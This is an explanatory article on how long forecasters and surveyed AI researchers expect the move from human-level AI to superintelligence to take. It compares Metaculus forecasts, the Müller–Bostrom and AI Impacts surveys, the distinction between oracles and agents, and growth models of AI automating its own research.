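# How long from human-level AI to superintelligence: the forecasts, and the difference between oracles and agents

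## What exactly is being forecast?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. People who expect it to be built generally expect roughly human-level AI to come first. Some expect months to pass between the two, and others expect decades. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is called "takeoff", and its length affects how much chance governments, companies and researchers would have to react while it was happening.

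Any estimate of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence needs a milestone for the start and another for the end. Forecasters have used several of each, and the choice can change the estimate by years even if they agree about the technology.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's speeds

The idea that machines might quickly go from good to far better than human dates back to the mid-1960s, when the British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including a better successor to itself, and the successor would be a better designer still. Good called the result an "intelligence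 explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, because it only spells out a definition. But it includes no rate, and Good's reasoning would be the same whether one round of redesign took a week or twenty years. The gains might also shrink from round to round, in which case the process could level off. Good doesn't address this possibility when he says that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

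Good's argument also starts too late to cover the interval that forecasters now debate. His machine is already far beyond any human when the explosion begins, so it is superintelligent by today's definitions. To apply the argument to the earlier interval, one has to assume that a machine only about as good as human AI researchers would already speed up AI research a great deal. This is plausible, since its owners could run many copies of it at once, but it needs its own evidence.

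The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the present vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The definition of superintelligence given above is his. "Virtually all domains" excludes a chess program, however strong, and "greatly exceeds" excludes a system that merely edges past the best human experts. In his fourth chapter Bostrom asked how long a machine that had reached human level would take to become radically superintelligent, and he sorted the possible answers into three speeds:

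- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days

Bostrom also marked three points beyond human level. The first is what he called the crossover, where the AI begins to supply most of the effort that goes into improving it. Later a single system becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and after that comes what he called strong superintelligence. Good's reasoning begins to apply at the crossover, because progress then depends mainly on how fast the AI can do the work rather than how fast people can.

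The speeds matter because they allow different responses. Over decades, legislatures can pass laws, find that they work badly and amend them, but in a takeoff lasting days, people would have only the preparations they had already made. The three labels are a bit rough, though. Bostrom's bands have gaps between them (a takeoff of three weeks belongs to none), and two people can easily disagree about whether the same takeoff is "fast" or "moderate", so a duration in months is usually more informative than a label.

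### Where the clock starts

The lowest starting bar in common use comes from Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from its members and combines them. A user called Anthony (2020) opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* in January 2020. An early version had a grander title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and it set four tests. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can handle the general run of intellectual tasks; "weak AGI" is shorthand for a system that passes these four:

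- It reliably passes a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for text-only conversation.
- It scores 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can settle only with common sense.
- Working from images of the pages, it reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
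- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of real-time play.

One "unified" system has to do all of this, so a bundle of four specialised programs would not count. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on screen while it plays. Metaculus fairly described the tests as easy for a typical college-educated human, so the bar is low. None of them involves holding down a job, planning over weeks or doing research. They also don't test the ability to design AI systems, which is the one ability Good's argument needs.

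Current systems have met at least two of the four tests and arguably three. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, counted three as met by OpenAI language models: the Winograd test by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. Only the Atari game remained on his count. This is a second-hand report of a social media post. It also credits a different model for each test, whereas Metaculus requires one system to meet all four. That difference probably matters little, since newer models can generally do what older ones could.

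The Turing test is the more doubtful entry. Metaculus's administrators read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd-style questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, called it the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A model that passes for human with casual judges may fail with judges who know which questions are likely to expose it.

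The game has been an obstacle for some time. In notes on AI timelines from around 2023, the software researcher Andy Matuschak was already fairly confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but he was unsure about *Montezuma's Revenge* because the model ran too slowly to play in real time. AI companies may also simply have little reason to try.

Metaculus had not resolved the question by mid-2026, when its list of AGI questions still showed a live forecast from about 1,800 people. If anyone disputes whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote, but the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. A panel could therefore rule next year that a model already on the market qualifies, and every forecast that counts months from weak AGI would then have to count from the day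 that model was first described.

Metaculus also has a stricter question, on the "first general AI system". *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, on the prediction market Manifold, is a copy with the same criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to unmask the machine. It must score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad question-and-answer test by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one attempt at each. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.

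The weak version also used a typical graduate as its standard, whereas here Metaculus requires only that "at least some humans" can complete each test. Matuschak thought criteria of this sort looked more like a weak superintelligence than like AGI. An AI could outdo every human research team at designing AI and still fail the model car test because it lacked steady robotic fingers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive performance, so superintelligence in his sense could arrive before the "first general AI system", making the interval between them negative.

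Surveys of AI researchers use a third starting point, high-level machine intelligence or HLMI (some writers expand the first two letters as "human-level"). According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an article that compares several sets of predictions, HLMI requires AI systems that outperform humans on all tasks. The article distinguishes HLMI from "transformative AI", which could reshape the world by complementing people at some tasks without beating them at every one. Definitions of HLMI vary widely between surveys. A machine that does most jobs as well as an ordinary worker would be much easier to build than one that does every task better than people.

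For a given date of superintelligence, the interval is longer if it starts from a milestone that is easier to reach. A forecast of two years from weak AGI is very different from a forecast of two years from HLMI, which puts superintelligence later if HLMI comes after weak AGI.

### Where the clock stops

Bostrom's definition is useful as a concept, but it makes it hard to judge when superintelligence has arrived, because nobody has said how much "greatly" is or which domains "virtually" excludes. Metaculus needed a definition that a judge could apply. In December 2021, a user called casens opened its question about the wait between weak AGI and superintelligent AI, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be...* The question defines a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in that field.

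Physical tasks count. The examples include competing in the top ranks of professional video gaming and of physical sport, preparing and serving food, giving psychotherapy, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and designing software and AI systems at a professional level. The AI may design other systems to do the work, such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery.

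It also doesn't need to have every skill in advance. It qualifies if it can learn or invent the ability to do any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and with computing power and resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. This clause addresses the problem that an AI might pass the best humans at one thing after another over a long period, with no obvious day on which it became superintelligent. The requirement is also demanding, because a system that could design a surgical robot in an afternoon would still need someone to build the robot within the week.

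This definition covers bodily skills, which Bostrom's leaves out, but it only requires an AI to equal the best humans, while Bostrom's requires it to exceed them by a large margin. An AI could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

If HLMI means outperforming humans on all tasks, a system that reaches it already meets most of Metaculus's requirements for superintelligence. The main remaining step is from outperforming people in general to outperforming the best people in each field, so the time between the two milestones should be short almost by definition. A forecast of the time from HLMI to a mind far beyond all of humanity is a much more substantial claim.

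### Oracles and agents

One further end point depends on the distinction between oracles and agents. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A route planner on a phone behaves like a small oracle, because it displays a route to the airport and the person decides whether to follow it. A self-driving taxi may use the same map and choose the same route, but it is an agent because it then steers, brakes and changes lanes until it gets there.

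The term "oracle" comes from discussions of AI safety. *Oracle AI*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the oracle as a proposed solution to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and says Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest it. Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, discusses oracles alongside what Bostrom called genies, which carry out a series of limited tasks for a user. The related entry *Oracle* treats oracles as a subtype of genie designed to answer questions safely and do nothing else. Writers often also assume that an oracle is "boxed", meaning that its operators confine it and restrict its contact with the outside world, but boxing is a precaution and not part of the definition. People disagree about whether a very capable oracle would stay an oracle.

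The oracles discussed here are ordinary programs that can be wrong. The word has an older meaning in the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves some class of problem, possibly one that no real computer could solve.

Oracles can also be very narrow. One example on Arbital is a system that does nothing except safely report that a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, people might manage to build this but cannot see how to save the world with it. So "superintelligent oracle" has to mean something much broader, presumably a system that answers nearly every kind of question far better than human experts can.

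The forecasts do not make clear how much broader. In May 2020, Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters how soon a superintelligent oracle would follow a weak AGI, in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be...*. The criteria for resolving the question could not be found. Saved copies of the page from December 2024, March 2025 and autumn 2025 include the title and the forecast but not the criteria. It is therefore unclear, for instance, whether a system that searches the web before answering still counts as an oracle. Another Metaculus user, Haifisch, asked whether an oracle superintelligence will come before a general one, and a saved copy of that page also lacks criteria. Forecasts on both questions are best read as answers to the questions as worded, with the words taken in their ordinary sense.

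### A different question from "when will AGI arrive?"

Public discussion of AI forecasts is mostly about the date of AGI. The length of the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence is a separate question, and Bostrom covered the two in separate chapters. Suppose two people both expect human-level AI in 2030. One thinks it will improve itself to superintelligence within a year, while the other thinks chip shortages and slow experiments will stretch the process to 2060. They agree on the date of AGI, but their dates for superintelligence are 29 years apart. A third person expects human-level AI in 2070 and superintelligence a year later. She disagrees with the first by forty years on the date of AGI but agrees with the first about the length of the takeoff.

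Matuschak noted one connection between the two questions. If takeoff is very fast, AGI and superintelligence will arrive at nearly the same time. But one date alone is not enough to determine whether takeoff will be fast.

Between December 2024 and October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligent AI dropped from about 42 months to about 33, even though the median date for weak AGI was September 2027 at both times. Far fewer people answer the question about the interval than the one about the date, so the two medians come from partly different groups of forecasters.

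## How long do surveyed experts and forecasting platforms expect it to take?

The median estimate among Metaculus forecasters is a little over two years from weak AGI to superintelligent AI. Surveyed AI researchers have been more cautious. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The two groups measure from different starting points, and both are very unsure.

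The table sets survey figures from two projects beside the Metaculus forecasts. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a survey by the research group AI Impacts and compared them with the 2016 round. In the Metaculus rows, the brackets show the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the probability.

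| Date | Who answered | Start | End | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, 170 replies | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | Far better than every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey, in Grace and colleagues | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than humans | Vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 |
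| 2022 and 2023 | AI Impacts surveys, in Grace and colleagues | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Nov 2024 | Metaculus, 283 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 42.2 months (12.1 to 142); 11% beyond 50 years |
| July 2025 | Metaculus, 320 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 29.9 months (8.2 to 120); 12% beyond 50 years |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Metaculus, 332 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 32.8 months (9.5 to 135) |
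| July 2026 | Metaculus, 357 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 28.1 months (8.5 to 117) |
| Dec 2024 | Barnett's Metaculus question, 231 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 19.7 months (4.5 to 119); 16% beyond 30 years |
| March 2025 | Barnett's Metaculus question, 233 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 19.1 months (5.0 to 98); 15% beyond 30 years |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Barnett's Metaculus question, 240 people | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 22.4 months (5.0 to 159) |

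### What the Metaculus medians hide

The median forecast for superintelligent AI fell from 42 months to 28 between November 2024 and July 2026. Most of the drop had happened by July 2025, and the forecast then rose by about three months before falling again. Another 74 people joined the question in that time, so their forecasts may account for part of the change.

The oracle forecast barely changed. Haifisch's question page listed it at 20.8 months in October 2024, and it was 22.4 months a year later. Another copy of Barnett's question from autumn 2025, the latest period with a known figure, shows 21.2 months, so a difference of a month or so probably means little. Forecasters have consistently expected the oracle sooner than the superintelligent AI. The gap between the two medians shrank from about 22 months in late 2024 to 10 months in October 2025 because the forecast for superintelligent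 AI came down.

These medians are less precise than they sound. In July 2025, when the Metaculus median was 29.9 months, forecasters put a 25% chance on less than 8.2 months and a 25% chance on more than ten years. They also put 12% on more than 50 years, the upper limit of the question's scale, and about 1% on less than a day.

The median forecast for takeoff is 30 months, with at least a one in four chance that it takes less than nine months and a one in four chance that it takes more than a decade. A government would need to prepare very differently for these two cases, and it can't tell from the median alone which preparations to start on.

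The average is at least 97 months, or about eight years, which is more than three times the median. This minimum counts every outcome at the shortest time in its range. The 12.1% chance of more than 50 years contributes about 73 of those months (12.1% of 600). Nobody can calculate the actual average, because "more than 50 years" could mean 51 years, 500 years or never.

Each of the hundreds of forecasters submits a spread of probabilities, and a combined range this wide could have two causes. Every forecaster might be unsure, with a forecast running from months to decades. Or they might be split between people confident that the wait will last a few months and people confident that it will last decades, in which case hardly anyone would think the median was likely. The median and quartiles could be identical in both cases.

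Between November 2024 and July 2025, the median forecast dropped by a year, but the probability of a wait longer than 50 years rose slightly, from 10.7% to 12.1%. Some of that probability may come from people who doubt that machines will match the best athletes and surgeons, which the question's definition of superintelligence requires. They could still expect AI to overtake scientists quickly.

The oracle forecast has an even wider spread, with an upper quartile about 32 times the lower one in October 2025. Its scale ends at 30 years rather than 50, so the 15% beyond the end of the scale in March 2025 isn't directly comparable with the 12% for superintelligent AI.

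Forecasters also have had no practice at predicting a takeoff, because nobody has ever observed one. When they forecast next month's inflation, they soon find out how wrong they were and can adjust. Metaculus has scheduled its question about superintelligent AI to resolve in 2200 and its oracle question in 2300, though either could resolve much earlier if the event happens. A good record on short-range questions is some evidence of good judgment, but weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a takeoff.

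### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", so that their milestone didn't depend on the vague idea of "human-level intelligence". They then asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30 years.

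They sent the questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups, and 31% replied. The median answers varied a lot between groups:

- Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who mostly did theoretical work and were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, gave 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30. Of 88 people, 43 replied.
- Participants in two Oxford conferences in 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its risks gave 15% and 90%. Of 111 people, 72 replied.
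- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, gave 5% and 55%. Only 26 of about 250 replied.
- The 100 most cited living authors in AI gave 5% and 50%, with 29 replies.

The overall medians of 10% and 75% therefore depend heavily on who replied. People from the Oxford conferences, who were committed to general intelligence as the goal of AI research, supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The simple average of the four groups' medians for 30 years is about 64%. The most cited researchers, probably the group most people mean by "AI experts", gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI.

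Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect systems to reach superintelligence in "less than 30 years" after HLMI. This summary omits the probability respondents gave, so a reader could easily take it for a consensus. The answers varied widely. The mean probability for superintelligence within 30 years was 62%, well below the median of 75%, because some respondents gave very low probabilities. For 2 years, the mean was 19%, nearly twice the median, so a minority must have thought a very quick takeoff much more likely than the typical respondent did.

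Sceptics may also have been less willing to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by picking 28 people who hadn't replied and pressing them to answer. Three did, and their dates for HLMI gave no sign that non-respondents expected it later. But three people are too few to show much, and the comparison didn't cover the interval between HLMI and superintelligence.

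The question may also have been awkward for people who doubt that HLMI is possible. Seven respondents chose "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% probability, and 28 chose it for a 90% probability. These respondents then had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate how fast it would be surpassed. Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to gauge perceptions, and that readers shouldn't treat the answers as well-founded predictions.

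### The AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys define HLMI much more strictly. Machines reach it when they can, without human help, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The surveys then asked about AI vastly better than humans across all professions, again within 2 years and within 30 years.

Grace and colleagues had many more respondents than Müller and Bostrom. The 2022 round had 738 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round had 2,778 from six leading venues. Grace and colleagues point out that these people are experts in AI research but not necessarily in forecasting.

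The 30-year figure fell from 75% in 2012–13 to 60% in 2023, probably because the two projects surveyed different kinds of people. The AI Impacts respondents were mostly like the technical researchers in the earlier survey, whose medians were 50% and 55%. The AI Impacts figures were 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that opinion among technical researchers has been fairly stable and may have risen a little. The definitions also changed between the two projects, so a difference of five or ten points is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

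The median chance researchers gave of vastly superhuman AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed at 10% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047, with nearly all of the change coming after the 2022 survey. Researchers apparently came to expect human-level AI considerably sooner, but they didn't expect the next step to be any faster.

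Respondents to the same surveys also answered two questions about the speed of change after HLMI that were not directly about superintelligence. One was about a dramatic increase in the worldwide rate of technological progress. The median respondent gave this a 20% chance within 2 years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30, higher than the corresponding figures for superintelligence. The higher figures make sense if many machines, each only somewhat better than a person, could together speed up technological progress.

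The other question asked how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was "even chance", which the survey defined as 41% to 60%.

Giving about 50% to this argument can be consistent with giving only 10% to superintelligence within two years. Someone might expect the feedback to take four years, or think that technology could advance ten times faster while AI remained only moderately better than the best people. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

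AI Impacts published a fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 of them. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved another five years earlier, to 2042. It's unclear whether this round repeated the questions about the years after HLMI, so the latest known answers about that interval are from 2023.

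About 10% of the people invited to the fourth round replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its sample. This could matter more for the interval than for most questions, because company researchers can see how much their own AI systems speed up their work, although they may also have reasons to talk up their employers' prospects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that expert surveys in general may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

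### Most of the disagreement is about the first few years

Over the long run, the difference between the Metaculus forecasts and the surveys is fairly modest. It looks larger because the Metaculus forecasts are given as a number of months and the survey results as probabilities for fixed periods, but the two can be roughly compared at 30 years. In July 2025 the Metaculus forecast had 75% of its probability within ten years of weak AGI and 88% within 50 years, so its probability for 30 years must lie between these figures. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 75% for 30 years after HLMI, and the AI Impacts respondents gave 60%.

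The gap between the Metaculus forecast and the survey is much larger over two years. The July 2026 Metaculus forecast implies a chance between 25% and 50% that superintelligent AI would follow weak AGI within two years, probably closer to 50% because the median is 28 months. The survey respondents gave 10%.

The starting points make the gap more surprising, since weak AGI is the easiest of the milestones and the wait from it should be the longest. But Metaculus doesn't require AI to be far better than people at the end point, which makes the gap less surprising. It's hard to say which effect is bigger. The forecasts also come from different years. The surveys with known answers on the interval all predate 2024, and some respondents might give a shorter interval now.

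### Why one can't just subtract the dates

Many surveys ask when AGI will arrive, and a few also ask when superintelligence will. It's tempting to subtract one median date from the other, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose three people give the following forecasts:

- Ana expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031.
- Ben expects AGI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2060.
- Chloe expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence in 2052.

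The three people expect waits of 1, 25 and 2 years between AGI and superintelligence, so the median wait is 2 years. Subtracting their median date for AGI (2035) from their median date for superintelligence (2052) gives 17 years instead. To learn how long people expect takeoff to last, researchers have to ask them directly, or at least keep each person's two dates together.

Müller and Bostrom describe an older poll by Baum and colleagues, who asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when machines would reach several levels of ability. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a school exam meant for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The gap before Nobel-level research is therefore five years if measured from the Turing test, or 15 if measured from the school exam. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the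 sample was small and the poll did not ask about the gap directly.

The same problem affects a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives some of the results. About 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, meaning a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 44% expected it within five years. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

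These percentages mean that about 23 respondents thought AGI already existed and about 6 thought superintelligence did. Even if all 6 were among the 23, at least 17 believed that AGI had arrived and superintelligence hadn't, so in their view the interval had already started. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence of how common the view is among AI researchers in general. The percentages also don't provide a median estimate of the interval.

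Forecasts about AI's effects don't always imply an interval either. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a round of forecasting that the Forecasting Research Institute held in April and May 2026. A panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated how large AI's effects would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Their expectations had risen over the previous nine months. But a panelist could give a very high rating because they expected human-level AI to spread through the whole economy by 2040, without expecting superintelligence by then.

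### A writer who declines to give a number

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

Alexander also forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than 10. Like takeoff, the gap starts at AGI, but it measures how quickly employers adopt AI, which depends on things like regulation and training. An AI company could build superintelligence in its own data centres before most law firms had adopted earlier models. Alexander allows that superintelligence could shorten the gap, because it might be very good at organising its own adoption.

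Alexander gives no number for how fast AI would improve itself. He says he doesn't know and doubts that anyone else does. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether AI could improve itself in this way and when it might happen. Alexander finds the speed hard to predict because progress depends on some combination of research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when there is far more talent than computing power to support it. He writes that progress might "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or might "go vertical".

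## How could AI that does AI research shorten the interval?

Good gave no rates for his intelligence explosion. Later writers have tried to supply them, usually for the narrower case in which AI does AI research. If that research speeds up as AI improves, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be much quicker than earlier progress.

If a company's AI could do all the work of its human researchers, the company could run many copies of it at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided such an AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. The copies would look for better software, including training methods, data and code. If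 they found a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company could run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce would start on the next improvement.

Better chips would help too, but new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use improved software almost immediately. If better software alone kept AI progress accelerating, with hardware and human staff held fixed, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion.

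The new workforce would give research a large one-time speedup even without any feedback. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guess that it might cut the time AI efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. Efficiency here means the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. After that, progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling took less time than the one before.

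### Solomonoff's doublings

The simplest version of the mathematics goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI systems now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in 1 year. The one after that takes 6 months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

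Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of the fourth year, so any number of doublings fits within four years. The tenth doubling, which makes computers about a thousand times faster than at the start, finishes a day and a half before the four years are up. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote, a date by which it has passed every finite level.

These numbers come from a simplified retelling by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Solomonoff's original calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was more careful and gave slower progress. He assumed that the cost of computing initially halved every four years, and expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His AI workforce grew only as fast as people bought machines for it, so the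 date of the asymptote depended on their budget. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much computing capacity as the whole human computer science community, his equations reached infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

Solomonoff thought a budget of ten million dollars a year was reasonable, which corresponds to the 11-year case. He also allowed ten years to get from one machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields to ten thousand such machines. He therefore estimated about 21 years from that first machine to one with many times the capacity of the computer science community. That is about five times as long as the interval in the toy case.

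He didn't believe in the infinity either, and warned that infinities in science usually mark the point where an equation stops being valid. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used a similar series of doublings to introduce the idea of explosive growth. In a 1998 email, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he said he had meant it as an illustration, not as a plausible scenario. He wrote that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever, and that the example covered increases in speed but not in intelligence.

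### What if improvements get harder to find?

The toy case assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In most fields, researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson account for this in a model where AI researchers write papers, and enough papers double the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run.

Suppose we start with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. If it takes two papers to double the number of researchers, the first doubling takes two months. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

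Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the whole series of doublings takes eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

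### The equation and its threshold

Most recent models express the same idea with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which the technology improves. For AI software, A is efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Researchers sometimes try the same ideas or wait for each other, so λ is normally below 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 62% faster.

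The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, a fixed number of human researchers would improve efficiency at a slower and slower percentage rate. If β is 0.5, for example, that rate would fall by about 29% each time efficiency doubled.

AI changes this by supplying the labour. If a company has a fixed stock of computing power C, the amount of AI labour it can run is C × A, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

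dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Only A changes over time now, and how it grows depends on its exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is 1, efficiency grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. If p is below 1, that percentage falls as efficiency rises. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve rises without limit as it approaches a finite date.

The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the "returns to research", r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. To see why, suppose the workforce grows at a steady rate. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at λ/β times that rate, because this is where the boost from extra researchers just offsets the growing difficulty. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the record of human research, before AI has taken over any of it.

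Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here, which can be confusing because r and p are usually different numbers, although both have a threshold of 1. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.4 and p is 1.2.

The software loop is the narrowest version of the idea. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a wider one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, in which advances in one area of research help the others and the extra economic output pays for more research. Similarly, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

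### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and the AI needs ten doublings to become about a thousand times as efficient. According to the equation, each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. For p = 1.2 this factor is about 0.87, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. They form a geometric series, which has a simple formula for its sum:

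6 × (1 − 0.87^10) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 35 months

The table compares this with the threshold case and with a case below the threshold.

| Exponent p | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months | 484 months |

The first thousandfold improvement takes about three and a half times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. The next thousandfold takes more than 50 times as long, at 40 years compared with nine months. Which side of the threshold AI research is on therefore matters little if superintelligence is only a few doublings above human level, but matters a great deal if it is twenty doublings above.

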